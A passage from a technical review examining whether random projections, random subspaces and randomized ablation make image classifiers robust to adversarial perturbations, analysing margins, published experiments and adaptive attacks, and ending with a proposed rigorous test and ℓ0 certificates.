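If the score is linear near the input, m_on and m_off combine into a single margin distance m, given by 1/m² = 1/m_on² + 1/m_off². The table uses d = 3,072, r = 100, m_on = 2 and m_off = 0.2.

| Dimensions k | m_on | m_off | Combined margin distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (no projection) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 307 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
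| 100 | 0.36 | no unused dimensions | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.20 | no unused dimensions | 0.20 |

Keeping 10% of the dimensions gains almost nothing, because two thirds of the remaining dimensions are still unused. The gain is large when k is close to r. At k = r, the gain outweighs the loss only if m_on/m_off is above about √(d/r), which is 5.5 here. If m_on were 1, the best result in the table would be 0.18, slightly worse than with no projection.

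Even this estimate is optimistic for small k. It treats the distance within the data as a single fixed vector, but a random projection shrinks some directions of a 100-dimensional subspace more than others. At k = 307, it multiplies lengths by factors from about 0.14 to 0.50. At k = 100, the smallest factor is close to zero, so some differences between classes may disappear. Smaller starting weights reduce the sensitivity outside the data without this risk.

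Putting a projection in front of an already trained network brings no such gain. The leftover weights, which never affected clean images, are still there. Because Px generally lies outside the data subspace, these weights now add noise to the scores.

### Averages and votes

Averaging over many subspaces removes the noise, but it also removes the effect of the projection. With fixed weights, the average of w·Px over all subspaces is (k/d)(w·x), which always has the same sign as the original score. For n independent subspaces, the squared length of the averaged weight vector is about

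(k/d)²‖w‖² · (1 + (d/k − 1)/n),

so an attacker who knows all of them needs a perturbation of length

m / √(1 + (d/k − 1)/n).

At k/d = 0.1, this is 0.32m for one subspace, 0.73m for ten and 0.96m for a hundred. Averaging over more subspaces recovers the robustness that a single projection loses, but never makes the classifier more robust than the original.

A majority vote has the same limit. Scale w and x to equal length, which does not affect the sign of the score. Then

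w·Px = ¼(‖P(w + x)‖² − ‖P(w − x)‖²).

The vectors w + x and w − x are perpendicular, and the first is longer whenever w·x is positive. Projection to a random subspace is equally likely to shrink either one more, so the first stays longer in more than half of all subspaces. A majority vote over enough subspaces therefore gives every image, including every adversarial one, the same label as the original classifier. The majority is very small near the boundary. Blum's argument for a single random line implies that a fixed-weight classifier with γ = 1/70 gives the original classifier's label on only about 50.5% of lines.

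Retraining changes the outcome because each subspace gets its own weights. In the two-feature example, let v be a unit vector along a random line. The trained weight vector is v(v·μ)/(vᵀΣv), scaled as usual by the inverse variance. Averaged over all lines, the weight on feature i is proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ, compared with μᵢ/σᵢ² for the most accurate classifier. The second feature's weight is therefore 4 times the first's instead of 160 times. The averaged classifier is 91.8% accurate, with a mean distance of 0.68. An ℓ2 penalty of λ = 0.1 gave the same classifier without projection, so the benefit here is ordinary regularisation.

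Averaging a non-linear network's outputs over random subspaces can produce a classifier that differs from the original network and may be harder to fool. Px consists of about (k/d)x plus a random part perpendicular to x. For an image of length 14 at k/d = 0.1, the random part has length 4.2, about 20 times a margin distance of 0.2. Averaging smooths out details of the network's boundary that are much finer than 4.2. But the network also has to classify these heavily altered images correctly. The smoothing argument does not apply if each subspace has its own trained network, because each network can be steep within its own subspace.

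A vote among retrained classifiers is non-linear even if each classifier is linear. Blum describes a method that draws random lines until one classifies slightly better than chance, then combines many such classifiers by boosting, which gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. This method can reach high accuracy, but it uses the data to select the lines, and its guarantee does not cover perturbations.

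### Sparse weights and the ℓ∞ norm

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the smallest successful change per coordinate is |w·x|/‖w‖₁ before the projection and |w·Px|/‖Pw‖₁ after it. The projection can shrink this change much more than it shrinks the smallest successful change under an ℓ2 budget. Suppose w has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, so ‖w‖₁ = 1. Projecting w onto a random 307-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional space gives a vector with 0.1 in that position and small random numbers everywhere else. Its ℓ2 norm falls to 0.32, but its ℓ1 norm rises to about 13. Since the average score also falls to a tenth, the attacker needs less than 1% of the original change per coordinate.

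If all weights have the same magnitude, as in the earlier example, ‖w‖₁ falls from 30.7 to about 7.8. The required change per coordinate falls to 40% of its original value, a slightly smaller loss than under an ℓ2 budget. Choosing pixels at random avoids the spreading. It multiplies both the score and the ℓ1 norm by k/d on average, so the ℓ∞ distance stays about the same.

*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which projection helps. If the data lie in a subspace, projecting onto it leaves the images and their scores unchanged, and robustness to ℓ∞ attacks stays the same or improves as long as the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ does not rise. A random subspace generally does not contain the data, so projecting onto it changes the images. The projection also moves the ratio to about 0.8√d, or 44, whatever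 it was before. That is a large rise for sparse weights, whose ratio can be as low as 1, but a fall for evenly spread weights, whose ratio is 55.

### Experiments with input resolution

The largest experiments on input dimension reduce it by shrinking images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* compared 192 networks on photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and pictures made by ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task was to name the generator. Each network took images at one resolution, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. Robustness was measured as the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure and the corresponding ℓ2 length for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

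| Dataset | Squared change, 64×64 | Squared change, 400×400 | ℓ2 length, 64×64 | ℓ2 length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The higher resolution made attacks 6 to over 20 times easier per coordinate. The total length of the perturbation rose, but the length of the image rose more, by a factor of about 6.25.

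To compare this with a projection, suppose each small pixel is the average of a block of large ones. An attacker who alters the large image then has to change whole blocks, which makes the perturbation 6.25 times as long as in the small image. Measured in the large image, the perturbation needed to fool the 64×64 network on Food-30 has a length of about 12, compared with 5.2 for the 400×400 network. Shrinking the image therefore made this classifier more than twice as robust. The advantage would be smaller if the shrinking method used only some of the pixels in each block, as plain bilinear interpolation does.

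We should not expect a random subspace with the same number of dimensions to do this. Block averages keep most of a photograph's length because neighbouring pixels are similar. A random subspace with 2.6% of the dimensions keeps only 16% of that length. The experiments therefore support discarding fine detail rather than random dimensions. Lower resolution also usually reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

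One group of networks in the study does test what happens when the attacker is confined. These networks used a frozen image encoder, CLIP, which always receives 224×224 pixels, so the system first enlarged the 64×64 and 128×128 images. The encoder was the same at both resolutions, but an attacker working at low resolution could make only smooth changes to the enlarged image. Raising the resolution of the VegSeed images from 64×64 to 128×128 halved the squared size of the change needed to fool the undefended version.

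High dimension also let an attacker choose which wrong label to force with a relatively small increase in perturbation size. Forcing a particular label took, on average, 2.2 to 3.9 times the squared change of an untargeted attack, or 1.5 to 2 times the length.

Some theorems predict that adversarial perturbations become unavoidable in high dimensions if each class spreads widely through the input space. Real classes did not meet this condition. When the experimenters fitted a box around the images of each class, its volume shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, which made one such theorem's lower bound negative. The trend with resolution therefore needs another explanation.

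### Inputs chosen with knowledge of the projection

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee assumes that someone fixes the points before drawing the map. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* that anyone who knows a map into fewer dimensions can find a non-zero vector that it sends to zero. They ask whether limited precision restores the guarantee. For whole-number inputs between −B and B, they give efficient algorithms that find vectors whose projections are only about (1/B)√(k/d) of the expected length, up to logarithmic factors. They also give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better, although vectors with far shorter projections exist.

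This hardness protects against large changes that the projection hides. An attack on a classifier instead needs a small change that survives the projection, which is easy to find even with limited precision. An attacker can take any typical vector v in the subspace and change each pixel by one brightness step, up or down according to the sign of v's entry there. At least 80% of this perturbation's length survives the projection, compared with 32% for a perturbation chosen before the subspace is drawn, at k/d = 0.1.

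Keeping the subspace secret protects the classifier only temporarily. If an attacker can see a linear classifier's scores, they can recover all of Pw in d + 1 queries by changing one coordinate at a time. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,073 queries.

Computer scientists have studied a system that reveals less, reporting only an estimate of the input's length computed from a hidden linear map. Moritz Hardt and David Woodruff proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (2012) that an attacker can make any such estimate fail with a number of adaptive queries polynomial in the dimensions. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) shows that a number of queries proportional to k is necessary and sufficient when the map is Gaussian and the estimate is based on the length of the projected vector.

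More careful estimators, such as those that add noise to their answers, can withstand more queries, about k². *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) describes an attack in which each query is a fixed signal direction, scaled by a random amount, plus random noise. The attacker adds the noise vectors from inputs the system called long and subtracts those from inputs it called short. Noise whose length the hidden map exaggerates is added slightly more often, so the sum gradually turns towards a direction in which the system misjudges length. In tests on Gaussian maps with 100 to 1,000 rows, the error grew roughly with the square root of the number of queries. It grew more slowly for larger k and for noisier answers, but the added noise also made ordinary estimates less accurate.

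Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, prove that k² is the limit, up to logarithmic factors. Their attack makes nearly half the answers wrong in at least one round of queries, even if the system knows the attack and changes its estimator after every query. The theorem requires d to be more than 40 times k, so for CIFAR-10 it covers subspaces of up to 76 dimensions. For a subspace with 1% of ImageNet's dimensions, k² is about 2.3 million.

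These theorems describe the lengths of vectors and don't cover the labels a classifier assigns. Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may fail for a similar reason, since many attacks also add up small random changes that push the output in the same direction, but they leave this as an open question.

Using many random maps at once restores the guarantee. In *On Adaptive Distance Estimation*, Cherapanamjeri and Nelson (2020) store independent random maps, their number proportional to the input dimension d. They prove that, with high probability, at least 90% of the maps are accurate on every possible input. Their algorithm answers each query with the median estimate from a small random sample of the maps, so even an attacker who knows all the maps cannot find an input on which most of them are inaccurate. But these estimates approximate distances in the original space, so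 a classifier built on them would give nearly the same labels as one without projection, and an adversarial perturbation that fools the unprojected classifier would usually still work.

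## Experiments with classifiers trained on random projections

The algebra suggests that a random projection gives little protection against an attacker who knows the subspace, unless retraining happens to make the classifier rely less on a fragile feature. Several experiments nevertheless report large gains in robustness, but in most of them the attacker ignored the defence or did not know all of it. These gains therefore show mainly that perturbations computed on one network often fail on another.

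### An ensemble of projected networks

Carbone and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. Their RP-Ensemble starts from a convolutional network already trained on complete images and adds other networks to it:

1. Draw p matrices R₁, …, R_p, each with k rows of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/k.
2. Multiply every training image by each matrix, which gives p smaller versions of the training set.
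3. Train a separate network on each version. Apart from the first layer, these networks have the same design as the original one, but they share no weights.
4. To classify an image, project it with every matrix, add up the probabilities that the p new networks and the original network give to each label, and choose the label with the largest sum.

The projection matrices stay fixed after training, so the finished classifier is deterministic. The projection sizes were 8 to 20 on MNIST and 4 or 8 on CIFAR-10. These seem to be side lengths, since an illustration shows 25×25 projections of 28×28 digits. A size of 8 would then reduce MNIST's 784 dimensions to 64.

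Carbone and colleagues used four attacks to compute perturbations with a maximum size of 0.3 on the original network, then gave the perturbed images to the ensemble. The table shows the accuracy for some of the combinations they tried. For CIFAR-10, they report results for only two of the attacks.

| Classifier | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
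|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original network | 99.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 34.8% | 29.0% |
| MNIST, 6 projections of size 8 | 97.7% | 59.7% | 53.7% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| MNIST, 15 projections of size 8 | 97.5% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MNIST, 15 projections of size 20 | 98.4% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, original network | 76.5% | – | – | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 projections of size 8 | 67.7% | – | – | 61.0% | 53.6% |
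| CIFAR-10, 12 projections of size 8 | 63.0% | – | – | 60.8% | 58.8% |

They emphasise that the ensemble resists all four attacks to some degree, while a network trained on perturbations from one attack may fail against another. On MNIST, for example, a network trained on Carlini–Wagner perturbations was only 3.9% accurate on perturbations from projected gradient descent.

But the ensemble was never tested against an attack computed on the ensemble itself. The perturbations were designed to fool only the original network, which still has a vote in the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, this one vote seems to have caused most of the loss in accuracy. With 3, 6, 9 and 12 projections of size 8, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 14.1, 7.6, 5.3 and 4.2 percentage points, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of projected networks. A single wrong vote would produce this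 pattern if the projected networks were unaffected, because its share of the total shrinks as their number grows.

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for short perturbations that only just cross the original network's boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary can easily classify the perturbed images correctly. The other two attacks use the whole budget of 0.3 per pixel, so their perturbation of an MNIST digit can be up to 8.4 long, nearly the length of a typical digit. The ensemble misclassified 35% to 50% of the images perturbed this way, depending on the attack and the projections.

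An attacker who knows the matrices could differentiate the sum of the probabilities directly. If p₀ is the original network's probability for the correct label and pⱼ that of the network trained on projection j, the gradient is

∇p₀(x) + Σⱼ Rⱼᵀ∇pⱼ(Rⱼx).

Every part of this formula is easy to compute, so ordinary projected gradient descent would work, but Carbone and colleagues don't report trying it. They also don't report a comparison with an ensemble of networks trained on complete images from different starting weights, so it is unclear how much of the resistance comes from the projections and how much from having several networks.

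### A gradient penalty with random projections

Their second method, RP-Regularizer, trains a single network on complete images and adds a penalty to the training loss. One version projects each image x to Rx, maps it back to full size with the pseudo-inverse R†, and penalises the squared length of the loss gradient at the reconstructed image R†Rx. The other takes the loss gradient g at the original image and penalises the squared length of its projection, ‖Rg‖². Both draw new projections at every training step.

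On average, the second penalty is an ordinary penalty on the gradient's squared length. Each of the k entries of Rg has mean zero and variance ‖g‖²/k, so the expected value of ‖Rg‖² is ‖g‖² for every k, and the projection only adds noise to the penalty. (Carbone and colleagues' proof has an extra factor of d/k, which does not fit the variance they state.) They did not train a network with the same penalty and no projections, which would have shown whether this noise helps.

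On MNIST, the regularised networks were 36% to 52% accurate against projected gradient descent and 91% to 92% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, again with perturbations from the original network. Penalty strength had no consistent effect. At strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy against projected gradient descent was 39.0%, 52.4% and 42.6% for the first version and 42.4%, 36.3% and 45.8% for the second. Chance differences between training runs may explain much of this variation.

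On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack fell from 76.5% to about 57%, and the attacks hardly reduced it further. The second version was slightly more accurate on DeepFool's perturbed images (57.9%) than on the unaltered ones (57.1%). The perturbations evidently had almost no effect on this network, so the test gives little indication of how large a perturbation would fool it.

### Secret transforms

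A defender might try to keep the projection secret. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows the system's design and training data but not the secret key that determines how the system transforms each image. The paper mentions two earlier defences of this kind, the random projections of Vinh and co-workers (2016) and the random feature selection of Chen and co-workers (2018), and argues that known key-based methods lose accuracy because they discard useful data. To compensate, Taran and colleagues train several networks, each on its own transform of the images, and add up their outputs.

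The experiments tested three transforms. One shuffles the pixels. The other two apply the discrete cosine transform, after which one flips the signs of some coefficients within a band of frequencies and the other sets the whole band to zero. The table gives the error on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, without an attack and under the ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Transform | Networks | Error, no attack | Error, attack |
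|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 21% | 100% |
| Shuffled pixels | 1 | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| Shuffled pixels | 25 | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Flipped signs in one band per network | 3 | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| One band per network set to zero | 3 | 21.1% | 23.3% |

The results for shuffled pixels show that a defence can block this attack without filtering anything out. Shuffling discards no directions and leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged, so it would not hinder an attacker who knew the pixel order. Yet perturbations that fooled the unprotected network every time had almost no effect on a network trained on shuffled images.

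Secrecy was not essential either. Taran and colleagues set three bands with fixed sizes and positions to zero, without using a key, and the error under attack was still only about one point higher than with secret sign flips. Each defense retrains the network on altered images, which makes it different enough from the attacked network to resist perturbations made for that network.

Their attacker could also have trained a substitute system with other keys and computed perturbations that fool it under many keys at once, but they do not report this attack.

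### Attacking a defence that keeps changing

Some defences draw a new transform for every input. A gradient computed with one draw may then be a poor guide to the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solve this problem by attacking the average output. For a classifier f and a random transform t,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

so the attacker averages the gradients from several draws at every step. This method, called expectation over transformation, requires knowledge of how the defence draws its transforms but not of the particular draw it will use.

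The number of draws doesn't have to be large. For a linear classifier with fixed weights w that uses a new random subspace each time, averaging gradients works like the averaging over subspaces described earlier. At k/d = 0.1, the average of ten gradients has a cosine of about 0.73 with w.

Other defences include a step with no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues run that step normally to compute the output, but replace it with a similar, differentiable function to compute the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. If the step returns roughly the image it received, the replacement can return its input unchanged.

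"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. Two of the defences that fell to 0% accuracy used randomness: one removed hidden activations at random, and the other randomly resized and padded the image.

Their paper also lists signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients rather than because the classifier is robust. For example, a single-step attack may beat an iterative one, an attack that uses no gradients may beat one that does, or an attack with no size limit may fail on some images.

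*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) applied both techniques to three defences that randomly alter images before classification. The defences helped against attackers who did not know about them, but the adaptive attacks defeated all three, though more randomness forced the attacker to take more steps or use larger perturbations.

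### Repeated attempts

A random defence also gives an attacker a new chance each time they submit the same image. If a classifier labels a perturbed image correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, an attacker who submits the same image 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor. Repetition doesn't help against a defence that uses the same random numbers every time, because it always gives the same answer for the same image.

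Lucas and colleagues fixed the random numbers in three existing defences for CIFAR-10 and attacked both the random and fixed versions. One defence, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its two versions became equally robust with about five copies, far fewer than the 100 in its original design. The two versions of another defence, which refines the image with an energy-based model, also behaved almost identically.

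The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. It was 88% accurate under attack in its original form, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Most of the robustness therefore does not require noise that changes. The remaining 21 points could be a real benefit of randomness, or the attack could be less effective when gradients change.

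Lucas and colleagues also cite Gao and co-workers (2022) for the conclusion that randomness in many defences does not help against an attacker with full knowledge. This problem is hard to avoid with random projections. If a network has learned to give the same label under nearly every draw, it behaves much like a single fixed classifier, so a perturbation that clearly fools the average output will also work on most draws. Otherwise, the network makes more errors on ordinary images, and an attacker can keep trying until a draw gives the wrong label.

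### Random filters and adversarial training

Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, combine randomness with adversarial training. They replace 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 with Gaussian random filters, which they redraw between the attack and the classification. During training, they compute each perturbation with one set of random filters and update the remaining weights with another.

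Despite their name, random projection filters need not remove any direction. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, a first-layer filter covers 3×3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Forty-eight random filters turn these 27 numbers into 48, from which the original patch can be recovered exactly. Dong and Xu treat random projection as a way to inject noise and compare it with two simpler kinds. All the networks in the table had adversarial training.

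| Network | No attack | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 81.8% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.35% |
| Additive noise | 81.2% | 57.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Multiplicative noise | 83.2% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 78.3% |
| Random filters | 83.8% | 61.3% | 64.4% | 79.4% |

The AutoAttack and DeepFool results suggest that the attacks on the random networks were weak. AutoAttack is normally stronger than plain projected gradient descent, and it was stronger against the network without randomness, but it appears weaker against all three random networks.

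DeepFool has no size limit in this experiment, so it should be able to fool any of these networks, and it fooled the non-random one on almost every image. But its perturbations are only about 2% longer than they need to be to cross the boundary for one set of filters, and a new set can easily shift the boundary by more than that. The random networks' high accuracy therefore shows only that very short perturbations stop working when the filters are redrawn. Slightly longer ones might still work.

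The paper's main results don't include an attack with averaged gradients. Some of the reported accuracy would probably remain under such an attack, because adversarial training alone gives 47.7% under AutoAttack. The extra 16.7 points from random filters are much less certain. A simple check would be to attack the trained network with a fixed set of filters, as Lucas and colleagues did with other defences.

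The number and position of random filters also mattered. When Dong and Xu made all the first-layer filters random, accuracy without an attack fell to 73.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4% when they moved the random filters to the sixth layer and 48.1% when they moved them to the fourteenth, which is about the same as without randomness.

### A subspace built from blurred copies

*GraCIAS* (Shukla, Turaga and Anand, 2020) projects each image onto a subspace made from the image itself. The method blurs the image with 10 to 60 random filters, computes the principal components of the blurred copies, and keeps enough components to explain a randomly chosen 60% to 95% of the copies' variance. The projected image then goes to an ordinary ImageNet network. The subspace is therefore only partly random. It favours the smooth content of the particular image, which a subspace drawn without looking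 at the data cannot do.

The defence raised InceptionV3's accuracy from 0% to 42.5% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, computed on the undefended network with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels. Accuracy with the defence was lower against a single-step attack (37.6%) and higher against 100 steps (44.3%), possibly because longer attacks fitted their perturbations too closely to the undefended network.

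Shukla and colleagues then let the attacker take the defence into account. An attack that treated the projection as the identity when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 19.7%, and averaging gradients as well reduced it to 19.1%. The defence kept some of its benefit, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points for InceptionV3 and 23 points for ResNet50. Backpropagating through the projection might make the attack stronger, because treating the projection as the identity wastes part of each step on directions that the defence removes.

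### Detection by disagreement

In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020) use random subspaces to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them. They project the 512 activations in a network's last hidden layer onto eight random 16-dimensional subspaces. In each subspace, they find the class whose average activation vector is nearest to the image's. If too few subspaces give the same class, the system flags the image.

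On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an adversarial image looked more suspicious than a clean one 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the attack and the network. On mini-ImageNet, this happened 74% to 87% of the time. For attacks on CIFAR-10 that forced a chosen label, it happened 86% to 89% of the time with iterative methods but only 52% to 53% with the fast gradient sign method.

Drenkow and colleagues suggest that random subspaces reduce the influence of the fragile features that attacks exploit. Another explanation fits their results at least as well. If an activation vector is almost equally far from two class averages, for whatever reason, small random distortions of distance will cause different subspaces to assign it to different classes. Images misclassified because of random noise were also easy to detect, although the noise did not target fragile features. Detection also worsened when they increased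 the number of dimensions in each subspace from 16 to 128, which preserves distances more accurately.

An attacker might therefore evade the detector by moving the activations well past the boundary and close to the wrong class's average. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, most subspaces would then agree on the wrong class, so the attacker would not need to know which ones the detector uses. The attackers in these experiments knew the network but did not try to fool the detector, and Drenkow and colleagues leave attacks on the detector to future work.

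### More random features, more robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested random-feature classifiers, which multiply the image by a random matrix, apply a fixed non-linear function to each result, and train only a linear classifier on the resulting features. With Gaussian matrices, robustness was low when there were few features and rose steadily as the number grew. This held on three datasets of 28×28 images, for both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. It is the opposite of what one might expect if taking fewer random measurements of the image filtered out the harmful part of a perturbation.

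The random matrix stays fixed and the attacker can differentiate through it, so these attacks take the randomness into account. With 50,000 features, accuracy on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST was 89.7% without an attack and 42.9% against projected gradient descent with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255.

The feature counts that Yadav and colleagues name, from 5,000 to 50,000, are all larger than the 784 pixels of the input, so this experiment does not test small subspaces. A Gaussian matrix with that many rows discards no direction of the input. Adding features is more like averaging over more random subspaces, which also recovers lost robustness in the linear calculation. The classifiers with fewer features were less accurate on unperturbed images as well as less robust.

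The same study shows that testing with a single attack can be misleading. For matrices with Laplacian features, whose entries include some very large numbers, accuracy on the Japanese characters of KMNIST was 81.1% under projected gradient descent with a budget of 20/255. It was 8.6% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs.

### Selecting features by their robustness

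In a June workshop paper, *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) rank features by how much a first classifier relies on them and how little its accuracy changes when noise is added to them. They then train an ensemble of ten classifiers on top-ranked subsets of different sizes, with noise added to the training data, and use about a third of the classifiers, chosen at random, for each prediction.

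The attacker saw only predicted labels and searched for the boundary by repeated queries. The attack always succeeded against the original support vector machine but only 32.5% of the time against the ensemble, which was also more accurate without an attack (96.5% compared with 94.2%). Using every classifier for each prediction raised the success rate only to 35.6%, whereas leaving out feature selection raised it to 51.5%, so the choice of features mattered much more than the random choice of classifiers.

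The experiment used only 600 artificial points with ten features, so it is weak evidence about images. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues also did not test an attacker who repeats each query and takes the most common answer, which would remove much of the randomness.

### What a decisive test would contain

Of the designs above that use random projections or random features, only Shukla and colleagues' denoising and the Gaussian random-feature classifiers kept part of their accuracy in their own papers' tests against attacks fitted to the defence. Neither trains a network on a small random subspace of the image. RP-Ensemble does, but Carbone and colleagues tested it only with transferred attacks. Experiments therefore have not settled whether random subspaces filter out adversarial perturbations.

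To answer it, an experimenter would need to compare networks trained on k random dimensions, for a range of k, with several controls:

- A network trained on a random rotation of the image. Like a random projection, a rotation scrambles neighbouring pixels, but it discards nothing.
- A network trained on complete images, with enough regularisation to give it the same accuracy on unaltered images as the projected network.
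- For an ensemble, the same number of networks trained on complete images from different starting weights.

Without the rotation, we could not separate the effect of discarding directions from the effect of removing the local patterns that a convolutional network is built to use. This distinction matters because one network's error rose from 21% to 47% with Taran and colleagues' shuffled images, although shuffling removed no information. The regularised control matters because RP-Ensemble lost 9 to 15 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a network trained on complete images might also become more robust if it lost that much accuracy.

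The attacker should know every projection matrix, differentiate through all of them, and search from several starting points for the shortest perturbation that works. The experimenter should measure the perturbation's length in the original pixels, because rescaling after the projection changes lengths. If the defence redraws its subspaces, the attacker should average gradients over an increasing number of draws until adding more stops helping, then submit each perturbed image several times. A gradient-free attack would check the results, and accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows.

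The algebra gives no reason to expect the projected networks to beat the regularised ones in this test. If the projected networks consistently took larger perturbations to fool than any of the controls, over many draws of the subspace, that would be good evidence that discarding random directions weakens adversarial perturbations more than it weakens the signal.

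## Random subsets of coordinates against sparse changes

There is a proof that random subspaces filter out one kind of perturbation, but experiments have not shown that they do so in general. The proof covers an attacker with an ℓ0 budget, who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. If a classifier labels many small random subsets of the pixels and takes a majority vote, most votes come from subsets without altered pixels. The attacker can't prevent this, even with full knowledge of the defence.

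### From decision forests to randomized ablation

The voting scheme began as a way to improve accuracy. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features, and a tree that fits its training data perfectly often does worse on new data. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, gave each tree a random selection of the features, set the others to a constant, and let the trees vote. Forests of 100 trees, each using half of the features, were more accurate than a single tree on all four test datasets. Ho also pointed out that changing only a tree's unselected features does not change its output.

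Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, trace a family of security defences to this method. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, applied it to neural networks that classify images. They trained one network on images reduced to k random pixels. To classify a new image, they had the network label thousands of such reduced versions and chose the most common label.

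The network has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi encode a brightness s between 0 and 1 as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0). Another method, by Guang-He Lee and co-workers, replaced the dropped pixels with random values, so the network cannot reliably distinguish them from genuine ones. Its median guarantee was 4 pixels on MNIST, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's ablation method. On ImageNet it was one colour channel of one pixel, compared with 16 whole pixels.

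### The certificate

Let p(x) be the share of all k-pixel subsets for which the network gives image x a particular label, and let x′ be a copy of x with ρ altered pixels. If a subset contains none of the altered pixels, the network receives the same input from x and x′ and gives the same answer. The two vote shares can therefore differ only because of subsets that contain at least one altered pixel. Of the C(d, k) possible subsets, C(d − ρ, k) contain none, so the share that contains at least one is

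Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

and p(x′) is at least p(x) − Δ. If p(x) exceeds ½ + Δ, the label keeps its majority whatever values the attacker chooses.

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. With k = 45 and ρ = 8 altered pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the label is safe if its vote share exceeds 0.88. With 12 altered pixels, Δ exceeds ½, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to guarantee the label. When k/d is small, the formula can cover at most roughly 0.69 · d/k altered pixels.

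The subsets therefore have to be small. In a forest like Ho's, where each tree uses half the features, a single altered feature reaches half of all possible trees, so Δ is already ½ and the formula gives no guarantee.

The attacker changes ρ of the d input coordinates, and the classifier keeps k chosen at random. On average, the two sets share ρk/d coordinates, which is 0.46 in the MNIST example. When they share none, the perturbation is perpendicular to the classifier's subspace, so the projection removes all of it. The proof relies only on counting overlaps, so it holds even if the attacker knows the network and the list of subsets.

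An MNIST image has more than 10⁷³ subsets of 45 pixels, so nobody can compute p(x) exactly. Levine and Feizi estimate it from 10,000 random subsets and use a lower confidence limit, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

### Accuracy and guarantees

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for several values of k. The median certificate is the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of all test images are guaranteed a correct label. The last column gives the largest certificate the formula allows when the vote is unanimous. A colour pixel counts as one coordinate, so d is 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 50,176 for ImageNet.

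| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, no attack | Median certificate | Most the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 | 93.1% | 5 | 21 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
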